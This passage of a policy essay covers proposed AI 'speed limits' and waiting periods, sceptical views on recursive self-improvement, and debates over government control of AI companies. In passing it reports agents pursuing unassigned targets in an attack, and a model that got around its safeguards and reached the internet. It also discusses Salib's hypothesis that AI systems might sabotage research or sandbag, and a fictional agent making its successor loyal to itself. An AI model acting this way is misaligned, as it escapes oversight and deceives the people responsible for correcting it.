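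Amodei went further in September with his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". As Ball (2026) explains in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, two developments had changed Amodei's mind. AI systems were getting better at building their successors, and in the Hugging Face attack, a large group of agents had gone after targets that nobody had given them. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that democratic governments and industry govern the pace of AI together, and that the United States seek safety agreements with China while keeping its restrictions on chip exports. He admitted that although Anthropic's published risk reports ran to hundreds of pages, the company still chose what to include.

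The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, but President Trump rejected a slowdown. Amodei responded on 30 November with a more detailed plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which sets out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit that would prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole.

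Under the new principles, as summarised in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a developer would have to assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it or using it internally, and would have to disclose serious incidents. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the model for biological, cyber and other dangers. They would also test the company's security by trying to steal the model's weights and the company's algorithmic secrets. If the risk was unacceptable, the government could forbid internal training and deployment as well as commercial release, provided it followed a defined procedure.

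WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei also wants the government to stop developers from training or deploying models above set levels of ability unless safety and security have kept pace. A company could therefore be stopped if its models improved but its safety work did not.

The speed limit would require a developer to wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it to improve the capabilities of future models. A qualified agency could extend the wait. Amodei compares the limit to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor, and says it would give people time to study a model before developers use it to help build the next one.

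Large company mergers in the United States already work in a similar way. The companies notify the government and usually must wait 30 days, and officials who are worried can extend the wait by demanding more information. If officials do nothing, the merger may go ahead. Such a rule suits a fast-moving industry because the first delay does not depend on an official noticing the danger in time. It also gives officials a deadline. If they could not understand a new model within 60 or 90 days, they would have to justify an extension or let the research continue.

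Anthropic is trying a milder version. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research to make future models more capable, though safety and security work may continue. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company may lengthen the wait over time. Anthropic also postponed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said no incident had prompted this and the company had used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. He considers six weeks substantial because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

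People outside the company cannot easily confirm any of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic is the only source for both the original date and the new one, and that it decides when the security work is good enough. Anthropic also decides which research counts as capabilities work and has to wait, and which counts as safety work and can continue. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably could count as either. However, the company had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk. Tech Trenches takes this as a reason to believe that something was postponed.

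Amodei wants a statute because, he says, nobody should rely on large technology companies to regulate themselves. But the statute could also end up relying on them. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports the principles but doubts that the reports and audits would effectively constrain companies. He thinks a company could game a risk report if it wanted to, and that developers have not given the first embedded evaluators the same full access as employees, partly to protect their intellectual property. A waiting period would depend heavily on these evaluators, since a company would breach it by using a restricted model for prohibited research inside its own network.

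Amodei rejects a complete pause because he fears authoritarian states would build the most powerful systems first, does not want to lose the benefits of AI, and believes people can build it safely. Mowshowitz replies that the first reason applies only to a pause that leaves China out, and he wants Amodei to say whether he would support one that bound everyone.

On the scale of government control, Amodei's principles include reporting, audit and permission, but not direction or ownership. If Congress enacted them soon, the US government would hold binding power over AI research before any company had fully automated it. The forecast that governments will take control would then have come true in a loose sense, but because officials acted on a prediction rather than in response to a year of runaway research. If the speed limit worked, that year might never happen.

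### What a waiting period would do

An invented example shows how the length of the wait matters. A developer needs 120 days to get from one generation of AI to the next, and each new model has to help with research before the developer can build its successor. If no other useful work happens during a wait, each generation takes 120 days plus the wait, and the number of generations in a year is 365 divided by that total. The table also shows a developer that needs only 30 days per generation because AI systems do nearly all of the research.

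| Wait after each new model | Generations a year, 120-day cycle | Generations a year, 30-day cycle |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 12.2 |
| 14 days | 2.7 | 8.3 |
| 60 days | 2.0 | 4.1 |
| 90 days | 1.7 | 3.0 |

The same 60-day wait removes a third of the slower developer's model generations but two thirds of the faster one's. With a 90-day wait, the faster developer produces three generations a year, as many as the slower one would with no wait, so the wait cancels a fourfold increase in speed. Even if research and training took no time, a developer that had to wait 60 days after every model could produce only about six generations a year. A 14-day wait would allow 26, so Anthropic's trial version would restrain an intelligence explosion much less than the statute Amodei wants.

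The example greatly exaggerates the effect, because a real developer would keep working during the wait and could use the previous model, which might be only slightly worse. If the new model did research twice as fast as the old one, the developer would achieve as much in 60 days with the old model as in 30 days with the new one, so the wait would set it back 30 days instead of 60. If the new model was only 20% faster, the delay would be 10 days.

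In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) tried to measure this with a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. They found that a 14-day wait postponed superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by about four months, little more than the length of two such waits. In the invented example, every generation would add 60 days, so ten generations would take 600 days longer. The result depends on the forecasting model's assumptions about how quickly AI would improve, but the delay is small because research continues on an AI model that is only a little behind.

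Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Gould and Bostock conclude that his waiting period would not provide that much time. A 60-day wait looks like a weak way to slow AI progress, though an agency could extend it, and a few months might still be useful if evaluators used them to find a dangerous fault.

A statute would also have to define what counts as a new model. Developers can improve an existing model after its main training run, and if each improvement started a new wait, they would spend most of their time waiting. If none did, a company could avoid the rule by repeatedly upgrading the same model. Companies might also train fewer models and make each one a bigger advance, so evaluators would have larger jumps to understand. Unless the rule covered customers too, a rival could buy access to a newly released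 model and use it for AI research while the company that made it was still waiting.

One of Chan and colleagues' suggestions, a limit on how much capabilities may increase within a given period, would close several of these gaps because it would apply however a company achieved the increase. But officials would need a measure of capability that companies could not easily manipulate, whereas counting days requires only access to the company's records.

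OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, also prefer to regulate capability. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports the main proposals of their essay, which appeared on the same day as Amodei's. Altman and Brockman want society to limit how far superintelligent systems may exceed human intelligence. Developers would have to put safeguards in place before their systems crossed each of a series of thresholds. They argue that even an AI system built to follow instructions could become hard to control once people could no longer understand its decisions.

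Their proposal would stop progress at a threshold until the safeguards were ready, however long that took. A waiting period would end on a fixed date unless an agency intervened. The threshold is therefore the stronger rule if officials can tell where it lies, but judging how far a system exceeds human intelligence may be hardest when the answer matters most. A waiting period does not require that judgement. The two rules could work together, since evaluators could use the waiting period to find out whether a new model had crossed a threshold.

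### Whether the rules would protect the leading companies

Critics on the right and in the technology industry suspect that the companies asking for these rules would profit from them. The Blaze's *America doesn't need Dario Amodei's permission to build* (2026) argues that large firms can afford compliance and influence common standards more easily than new competitors can. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, says that rules aimed at companies with large legal teams would let those companies write the rules and keep out competitors. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he also complains that Amodei writes for pages about making AI behave well without discussing how to make its regulators do the same.

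Amodei published his proposals eleven days after Anthropic first sold shares to the public, on 19 November, in the largest listing on record, and the timing encourages suspicion. Hot Air, a conservative opinion site, claims that the auditors and institutions he wants to rely on have close financial and personal ties to Anthropic. Whether or not the claim is fair, a government could guard against such ties, because it would license the evaluators and could refuse anyone with a financial interest in a developer.

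The usual reply to objections about cost is that the rules would exempt small companies. Anthropic's June framework would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^25 computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. A start-up would be far below those levels. This answers the complaint about garages and students better than the complaint about competition, since a company would face the full set of duties just as it became large enough to challenge the leaders. Anthropic also wants to eventually replace the compute threshold with one based on capability, because dangerous models will probably need less compute in future. That change could bring smaller companies under the rules.

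The waiting period is harder to explain as protection for the leading companies. Anthropic's version applies only to models that advance the frontier. If a statute did the same, a company that was catching up could use its newest model at once while the leader had to wait, so the gap between them would tend to shrink. The licences and testing in Amodei's plan are easier to explain as protection, because the leaders already have large safety teams and a newcomer would have to build one.

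Common rules would also remove the competitive disadvantage of being cautious. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating most of its capable models in September, after one of them got around its safeguards and reached the internet, and said it had lost ground to competitors as a result. Altman and Brockman want shared standards so that a company that takes longer to secure its systems does not lose out to faster ones. Such standards would serve OpenAI's interests, but they would also help any smaller developer that wanted to be careful.

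### The cost to the American lead

A national speed limit would not bind China. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts the American lead at six to seven months. If Gould and Bostock are right that a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by about four months, and Chinese developers lost no time, the wait would cut that lead by more than half.

ChinaTalk argues that Chinese developers would slow down too if American companies did, because they rely on American work. They train on the outputs of American models, adopt methods that American companies have already shown to work, and read what American researchers publish. ChinaTalk estimates that without this help they would be 13 to 14 months behind.

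The effect on the American lead over China depends on the kind of slowdown. If American companies held finished models back from the public for longer, Chinese developers would wait longer for something to copy, and the lead might even grow. Restrictions on compute or on automated research, such as Amodei's waiting period, would slow the American companies themselves, and ChinaTalk expects them to shrink the lead, though probably not eliminate it. On these estimates, the United States could impose a 60-day wait without first reaching an agreement with China, but the slowdown of a year or two that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk would be much harder to impose alone.

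## The view that no single year of AI research will change that much

Amodei's waiting period would achieve little if automated AI research was never going to speed up much, or if the results took decades to affect anyone outside the companies. Sceptics have separate arguments for each possibility. Most accept that AI systems will do more and more of the research, but doubt that a year of it could produce anything governments would feel they had to control.

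Some sceptics used to rely on lists of tasks that AI systems could not do, but newer models have since completed many of those tasks. The better arguments would still apply even if AI systems kept improving on tests.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, set out the best-known sceptical case in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool that people adopt gradually and can keep under control, rather than a new species that becomes powerful by becoming intelligent. A normal technology can still have large effects, and they count electricity and the internet as examples. They distinguish a system's capability, meaning what it can do, from its power to change the world, and argue that a more capable system does not automatically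 have more power.

Narayanan explained why the effects take so long in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), his July keynote at a machine-learning conference in Seoul. After a model improves, companies have to build products around it, workers have to learn to use them, and organisations have to rearrange themselves, which takes decades. Factory owners first tried replacing steam with electricity and leaving everything else alone, which did not work. It took 40 years to develop factories that used electricity's ability to deliver power anywhere in the building, with machines laid out around an assembly line. The change also required new training, hiring practices and labour laws. No electricity company could have done all this for its customers, and Narayanan thinks no AI company can do the equivalent by releasing a better model.

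Some delays come from the physical world. A new medicine can need 10 to 15 years of clinical trials, however quickly a computer designs it. Some tasks also have a limit on how well they can be done. Nobody can forecast the weather precisely a year ahead, because tiny differences in the atmosphere grow until they ruin the forecast. Narayanan believes that a surprising number of tasks are already close to similar limits.

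He used to apply this reasoning more firmly to recursive self-improvement. O'Reilly, a technology publisher, quotes him as saying that its arrival would be no exception to the usual patterns. In the keynote, he said his framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, and gave recursive self-improvement as a possible cause. He still thinks it would not automatically lead to superintelligence, partly because the term covers very different achievements. It could mean a model that tries thousands of small changes to its own design and keeps those that work, a process researchers have automated for years, or one that replaces the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of people who work on AI worldwide.

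His best evidence comes from software. In a September 2026 note about Anthropic's automation figures, Narayanan pointed out that AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies. These companies release software moderately faster, but they still need engineers, and it is unclear whether their users are better off. He expects something similar when AI systems can do every research task that people know how to specify. People would still do the work that connects those tasks, which is essential but hard to specify.

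This argument works better against predictions of sudden economic change than against predictions about governments. A government may act because a technology is dangerous, and danger can spread faster than useful products do. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan concede that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt the technology, which is slow. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, did not depend on such adoption. Kapoor and Narayanan would respond by strengthening society's defences, but a year of very fast progress would give defenders less time to do so.

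Narayanan and Kapoor would be wrong about the pace if an advance in the laboratory transformed a regulated, physical industry within a year or two, or if a company that automated its last research tasks suddenly produced much more, rather than moderately more. The forecast that governments will take control could come true with a smaller change than either of these, because a model might give its owner a large military or hacking advantage while the rest of the economy was still learning to use the previous model.

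### Language models as the wrong route

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, argues that language models will not reach human-level intelligence because they learn mainly by predicting text. He thinks an intelligent system needs a world model, an internal picture of how things behave that lets it predict the results of its actions and plan. If he is right, a million automated researchers could spend a year improving language models and still not reach human-level intelligence. LeCun has founded a company to build systems with world models, so he has a financial interest in being right.

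LeCun has also argued mathematically that language models are unlikely to get long answers right. A model produces its answer one token at a time, and he assumed that each token carries a small risk of making the answer permanently wrong. With a 1% risk per token, an answer of 100 tokens would stay correct 37% of the time, and an answer of 1,000 tokens almost never would. Models now write far longer answers successfully because they can often notice and correct mistakes. Anthropic's models can complete half of the software tasks that take a person 12 hours, which they could not do if every error were permanent.

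Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, wrote in 2022 that deep learning was hitting a wall, but GPT-4 came out a year later and clearly improved on earlier models. His narrower complaint has held up better. He argues that language models fail unpredictably, especially on problems unlike those in their training data, so people cannot safely leave them unsupervised.

Narayanan's research group compared models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy rose sharply, but reliability, which includes consistency and the ability to tell whether a task went well, rose by only five or ten percentage points. Reliability matters because an agent that succeeds 70% of the time might always succeed on the same 70% of tasks, in which case a company could use it for those, or it might fail at random on any task, which would make it almost useless for unsupervised work. In May 2026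 the journalist Derek Thompson quoted the AI researcher François Chollet as saying that AI still could not do the whole of any job that existed in 2022.

Unreliability matters less in research if successes are easy to recognise. Andrej Karpathy, who now works for Anthropic, had spent months reducing the training time of a small chatbot to just over two hours. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* reports that he gave the job to an AI agent in March 2026, and within a week it had cut the time to one hour and 39 minutes through ordinary changes that he had missed.

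In Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Noah Smith quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel as saying that AI systems overtook the best people within a few years in fields where a computer can check the answers, such as competitive programming. Patel thinks much of AI research is like this and expects the same to happen there. Narayanan agrees that self-improvement could soon make models much faster and more efficient, because those qualities are easy to measure. He doubts it would make them much more creative, because nobody has a clear test of creativity.

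Even if language models can improve only so much, they could help researchers find something better. In his Harvard Gazette interview, Zittrain describes the view that systems with limited imagination could use existing human ideas to build and test systems quite unlike themselves. In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, Dean Ball, a policy writer who now works at OpenAI, imagines a company with 800 researchers who improve current methods and 200 who look for new ones. If LeCun is right, the 800 would be less valuable, but with automated assistants the 200 could test far more ideas, perhaps including LeCun's. The 200 might still have to wait for real-world data, such as recordings for training robots, which automated researchers cannot collect by themselves.

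If a language model invented an important new method without human guidance, that would be strong evidence against the sceptics' view. Narayanan's group has tried a small version of this test. The group gave AI agents a few thousand dollars and a machine-learning problem that human researchers had addressed in a paper they had not yet released, then asked those researchers to judge the results. The agents showed weaknesses in creativity and judgement, but Narayanan does not base his argument on these weaknesses, because newer systems might soon overcome them.

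### The slow parts of research

Suppose a research project takes ten weeks. Eight of those weeks go to writing code and analysing data, which an AI system can do. In the other two, people wait for a training run and decide what to try next, and the system cannot shorten that time. If the system works ten times faster than a person, the project takes 2.8 weeks. Even if it did its part instantly, the project would still take two weeks. Automating 80% of the work therefore makes the project at most five times faster, however intelligent the system is.

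In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2025) shows that AI's effect on any field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks limit overall progress. That share can be smaller than it looks. Narayanan estimates that coding and debugging were only about a third of a software engineer's work. If AI did them instantly and nothing else changed, engineers would be one and a half times as productive. The other two thirds may also grow, because people have more code to test, maintain and take responsibility for.

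AI research has slow parts that are hard to remove. New models generally take more computing power to train than old ones, so progress depends on how quickly companies can build data centres. Helen Toner, the lead author of *When AI Builds AI*, told Hindustan Times that paying customers also compete with researchers for the available chips. Ball adds that dividing the chips among research teams involves office politics, which seems much harder to automate than coding.

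A larger workforce does not remove these limits. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* points out that more researchers help only if they can work on different useful things at the same time. Narayanan worries that researchers who rely on the same few AI models will find this difficult because their ideas will become alike. There may also be few easy improvements left. Amodei has said that a company's researchers make its models about four times more efficient each year. Hyperdimensional considers the possibility that people already find most of the practical gains, in which case automated researchers might raise that figure only to 4.8.

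People who expect a large speedup reply that the automated share of research will not stay at 80%. Automating 90% of the work would allow at most a tenfold speedup, and automating 99% would allow up to a hundredfold. Toner and colleagues describe a scenario in which faster progress soon makes it possible to automate even the tasks that were hard to automate at first. Aschenbrenner expects automated researchers to waste fewer experiments, and Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that enough of them could make rapid progress through software improvements alone. But they would still need chips to test their ideas, and formal models differ on how far extra labour can make up for a shortage of compute.

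Even a fivefold speedup would fit five years of progress at the old pace into one year, and five years ago ChatGPT did not exist. The slow parts of research could therefore prevent a runaway acceleration and still allow enough progress in a single year to alarm a government. To argue that no single year will change much, sceptics need to show that those parts would limit the speedup to something closer to twofold.

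Anthropic may already have reached a twofold speedup. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal research. It concluded that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, mostly because of AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR saw no major bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. However, Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR is not confident about this, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the review. Outsiders cannot check METR's reasoning either, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*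 (2026).

People who read METR's report disagree about what it implies. Mowshowitz thinks it leaves no clear obstacle to full recursive self-improvement. In Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), Ball calls it "weak recursion" when people use a technology to make more and better versions of it, as Iron Age smiths did with iron. In "strong recursion", the technology plans and builds its successor alone. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, and Ball suspects that people did most of the specifying. He also notes that AI companies have enormously expanded the computing power their AI systems use for this work, so the speedup may depend on how much the companies can spend. The futurist Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), estimates that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, though he admits he could be wrong.

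The bottleneck argument would be much weaker if a company's progress kept accelerating while its chip supply and human staff stayed the same. So far the leading companies have kept buying more chips, which makes it hard to tell how much of the acceleration would have happened without the additional chips.

### Whether an AI system would want a successor

The law professor Peter Salib questions whether a capable AI system would choose to improve itself at all. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), he starts from a standard argument for fearing advanced AI, which is that people do not know how to make sure it shares their goals. A system that designed a more capable one would have the same problem. (Salib uses words such as "want" and "fear" as shorthand for how a goal-seeking system would act.)

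Suppose developers reward a system for making paper clips, and it learns to value bending metal because bending earned it rewards. It could train a better system with the same rewards, but that system might discover that casting paper clips is faster and learn to value casting instead. The developers would be pleased, but the original system would have created a stronger rival for the same metal. Real systems sometimes learn the wrong goal. Researchers trained one to open chests with keys in a setting where keys were scarce. When they moved it to a setting with twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it did not need.

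Salib argues that a system's behaviour would depend on the order in which it learned to recognise this danger, improve AI, and give a successor the right goals, which researchers call solving alignment. He expects the abilities to arrive in that order, because most people can understand the danger, few can advance machine learning, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that progress will level off at about human ability, "at least if AIs have their way". He suggests that AI systems might corrupt human researchers' data or add bugs to their code to keep it there.

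This argument challenges the classic story in which an AI system improves itself on its own initiative to pursue its own goals. It is much weaker against the forecast about governments, because there a company orders the work. Salib concedes that people could push AI beyond human level, perhaps by running millions of human-level systems together. They could also use narrow AI tools that have no awareness of their own goals, and so no reason to hold back.

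A system with its own goals might also cooperate out of self-interest. If it refused, its developer would probably train a replacement anyway, and the system would have no influence over the replacement's goals. By helping, it might pass on some of its goals. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 plans to make its successor loyal to itself rather than to OpenBrain.

Current models can explain why advanced AI might be dangerous, and they still do much of the work on their successors. This is only weak evidence against Salib, because the models may have no stable goals to protect. A system that clearly had such goals, understood the danger and willingly built a successor without having solved alignment would be much stronger evidence. Salib's case would be stronger if a model did suspiciously badly at research that would make AI more capable, but well at other work of equal difficulty. That might slow a company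 down, but officials who learned that AI systems were secretly resisting their developers would have another reason to take control.

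## The view that governments will not, or should not, take control

Even people who expect automated research to transform AI may think that governments will leave the companies alone, or that they should. These are separate claims, since someone could think government control unlikely and regret that, or could oppose it because it looks likely, as David Sacks does. Sacks, a venture capitalist, was President Trump's "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency until the spring of 2026 and now co-chairs the president's science and technology council.

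### The race with China

Trump's main reason for rejecting a slowdown is that the United States might lose its lead over China. On 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei's first essay on pacing the frontier, he told reporters that "negative forces" were "bringing up things that won't happen", according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump downplays AI curbs as US races China for tech lead* (2026). He also said that "whoever wins AI wins". He said some guardrails might be possible but named none.

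Reports differ on what Trump said at a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* quotes him as opposing "any form of robust regulation", while Hürriyet Daily News' *US opposes globalist regulation of AI* (2026) gives the phrase as "globalist regulation". The first wording would rule out a strong American statute, but the second might not. In both versions, he also rejected anything that would "control and stifle" superintelligence.

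Sacks told the radio host Hugh Hewitt that a country that falls behind finds it hard to catch up, because the leader may have made research breakthroughs and because software companies build for the platform that already has the most products.

Gordon Goldstein, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the race would be hard to slow even if the leading companies wanted to. Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, examines Anthropic's suggestion that developers in several countries slow down together and check on one another. He lists five obstacles, four of which Anthropic had acknowledged:

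- Past arms control agreements took decades to build, and AI is moving too fast for that.
- Training runs are easier to hide than missile silos, and a developer that cheated could take the lead.
- Inspectors would have to cover every serious developer in the world.
- Chip designers and manufacturers would have to cooperate, because nobody could enforce a pause without monitoring the chips.
- China is unlikely to take part. Goldstein considers this perhaps the greatest obstacle, and says that Beijing's interest in safeguards is largely an attempt to dull the American edge.

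Goldstein thinks Anthropic understated the danger. He expects self-improving AI to shorten the time between advances from months to seconds, which is hard to believe while training a model takes months. He also thinks a joint effort is worth attempting. The obstacles he describes apply to an agreement between countries, but a government does not need China's consent to inspect or restrict companies on its own territory.

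Rivalry can also lead a government to take more control. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department cited national security when it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its two newest models. According to Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026), Anthropic blocked everyone because it could not check its users' citizenship, and it says it had about 90 minutes' warning. Sacks defended the administration the next day. Competition with China therefore makes officials reluctant to slow American companies down, but it also gives them a motive to control who uses the models and how well the companies guard them.

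Opponents of control also cite China as a reason against it. "If we just pause all development, they will race ahead", Sacks said in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. This objection to a pause has much less force against reporting or audits, which need not delay anyone. Approval before release could cause longer delays. In August, Sacks called one proposal for a testing body a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for licences. He pointed out that federal regulators can take years to approve a new aircraft or drug (quoted in Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World*, 2026).

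ChinaTalk and Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, reply that Chinese companies would slow down too. But ChinaTalk still expects limits on automated research to shrink the American lead.

### Other reasons officials might hold back

A government that seized an AI company might not be able to run it. The blogger jhallard, in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, argues that what a handful of researchers know can decide whether a company is at the frontier or only average, and that specialists in different parts of the work cannot replace one another. If those people resigned after a takeover, the government would have the company's chips and existing models but might fall behind in developing the next model. The economist Tyler Cowen also doubts that the state has the capacity to run an AI company. According to TBPN Digest (2026), he argues that private companies built the strongest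 models even in China, where the state has a much larger role in the economy.

A government could take control and keep the expertise it needs by leaving the staff and managers in place, as the United States did when companies ran its plutonium plants. Full automation would also weaken the argument that dependence on experts will hold governments back. A company could then lose its best researchers and keep making progress, though officials would still need people they trusted to tell them what the systems were doing. Dependence on expertise is therefore a better reason to expect restraint before full automation than in the year after it.

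The cost of buying the companies is another obstacle. HeadTopics' *Global AI Regulation and Control Measures Under Scrutiny* values Anthropic alone at $1.6 trillion, more than a fifth of what the US government spends in a year. But the companies might give up shares voluntarily. *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'* (Ma, 2026) cites a report that Altman pitched a federal stake to Trump in early 2025, and that officials discussed the idea with AI executives again in 2026. Trump said the public could become "a partner with the companies".

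A small shareholding would bring the government money without giving it control. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would go much further, giving the public half of each large AI company and letting the government block decisions that could harm Americans. Trump's interest in a partnership shows that a president can oppose regulation and still be open to some public ownership.

Many officials also thought the danger was exaggerated, which gave them little reason to take over an AI company. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* recalls that Vice President Vance, speaking in Paris in February 2025, dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" and suggested that companies asking for regulation might want to crush future competitors. Three months later, Sacks said that loss of control and mass unemployment were legitimate worries, but that people were hyping them far beyond the evidence.

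Such doubts may not last. Platformer reports that a new frontier model made the administration reconsider. By July, officials were deciding which organisations could use the newest models, according to ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). In September, Garekar (2026) judged in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that significant safety legislation was unlikely before a major incident. That is compatible with Aschenbrenner's forecast that officials will respond slowly until something frightens them.

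Companies can also use their influence to keep the government away, but that influence has limits. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AI executives who had backed Trump's deregulation came to call his improvised crackdown worse than anything President Biden had proposed. By the end of November, the heads of several leading companies were asking for binding rules. They had signed a voluntary accord with the White House, but Congress had passed no new law in the eleven weeks since Amodei's first essay (*AI leaders beg*, Ya Libnan, 2026, reprinted from Axios). The companies' influence is no longer a clear reason to expect inaction, but their support has not been enough to produce a law.

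The Democrats won the midterm elections in November 2026 and plan to introduce many AI bills when they take control of Congress in January. Senators from both parties had already been negotiating a power to block the release of unsafe models. Trump could veto such a bill, and overriding him would take two thirds of both houses. His opposition is therefore a serious obstacle to a statute until he leaves office in January 2029, but a much weaker obstacle to orders from his own departments, since he would only have to change his mind.

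### Thierer's case against government ownership

Adam Thierer, a senior fellow who studies technology policy, argues that government control would be harmful even if it were easy to achieve. He makes this argument in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, published in June 2026 after Sanders proposed his bill and news emerged of the talks about federal stakes. Thierer rejects both "hard" nationalization, by which he means outright ownership, and "soft" nationalization, by which he means shareholdings and profit-sharing. Other writers use "soft nationalization" for control that builds up without any change of owner.

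Thierer first objects that government ownership would stifle innovation. Nobody knows in advance which ideas will work, so competing companies find out by trying them. Some of today's leading AI companies were unknown to the public a few years ago. If the government owned part of the industry, officials would have to decide which companies and technical methods to support, and Thierer expects them to protect what already exists. He also thinks government ownership would weaken the United States against its rivals, because private investment and openness to new ideas created its lead.

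He expects the companies to respond by competing for favours. His main example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, the federal agency that regulated American airline routes and fares. In 1971, the economist Alfred Kahn argued that a commission responsible for an industry tends to confuse the public interest with the interests of established companies. President Carter later put Kahn in charge of the board. Kahn decided the airlines had captured it so thoroughly that only abolishing it would help consumers, and he worked with Congress to dismantle it.

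Thierer's last objection is that officials would interfere with what AI systems tell people. He notes that the Trump administration used its special stake in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. He also accuses Brendan Carr, chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, of threatening broadcasters' licences over their coverage of the Iran war and comedians' jokes about Trump. An official with similar power over an AI company could press it to change its models' answers. This is Thierer's most persuasive evidence because it concerns recent uses of government power and does not depend on forecasts about AI.

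The airline example supports his case less well than it appears. Congress abolished the board that controlled fares and routes, but another agency continued to inspect aircraft and certify them as safe. A government could likewise inspect AI models for dangerous abilities without choosing which companies succeed.

Public ownership has also worked in some industries. Kim, in *Why we need a TVA for AI*, points to the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal corporation that grew out of a dam and factories built to supply explosives in the First World War. Henry Ford tried to take over the site in 1921, but Congress refused, and Kim credits the authority with helping to bring cheap electricity and economic growth to the region. But engineers already knew how to build dams, so this example does not answer Thierer's point about discovering new methods.

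His argument about competitiveness is harder to assess. Thierer (2025) himself told a congressional committee that China had caught up with the United States in AI, which suggests that a more powerful state does not necessarily prevent fast progress. Cowen would reply that private companies also did most of the AI work in China.

People who fear an intelligence explosion disagree with Thierer more fundamentally, because he sees slower progress as a drawback and they might want it. He prefers taxes and regulations that apply to every industry. Those could help with lost jobs or fraud, but they would not help officials notice that a company's internal systems had begun to improve very quickly.

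### Sacks's charge against the companies

Sacks thinks the AI companies have brought the threat of nationalization on themselves. In a post on 5 June 2026, he opposed Sanders's bill but said he understood its appeal, even to conservatives. He wrote that he could "almost support the Sanders proposal as a stupidity tax". Ma reports that he blamed chief executives who had publicised enormous risks without explaining the benefits. Altman and Amodei had begun to retract their predictions of mass job losses, but Sacks thought they had already lost the public's trust.

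Alex Karp, the chief executive of the data company Palantir, made a similar complaint. According to Fortune (2026), he spent six months telling other technology executives that the government was going to nationalize them. He objected especially to companies that boasted of replacing staff with AI when the layoffs had other causes.

In September, after Amodei's first essay, Sacks said it made no sense to run a frontier AI company while believing that frontier AI would end humanity, according to Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside’*. He said Amodei should let someone else lead the company if he could not explain how to make frontier AI safe. *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports that Sacks also argued that companies could slow down without Washington's permission.

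This is plausible as a prediction about politics. Ackerman, who wants the state to confiscate the companies, bases part of his case on Anthropic's own proposals for when a regulator should block a model. But a warning's political consequences don't affect whether it is true. If the risks are real and the companies keep quiet, voters will learn about them only after something goes wrong, and may then demand harsher measures.

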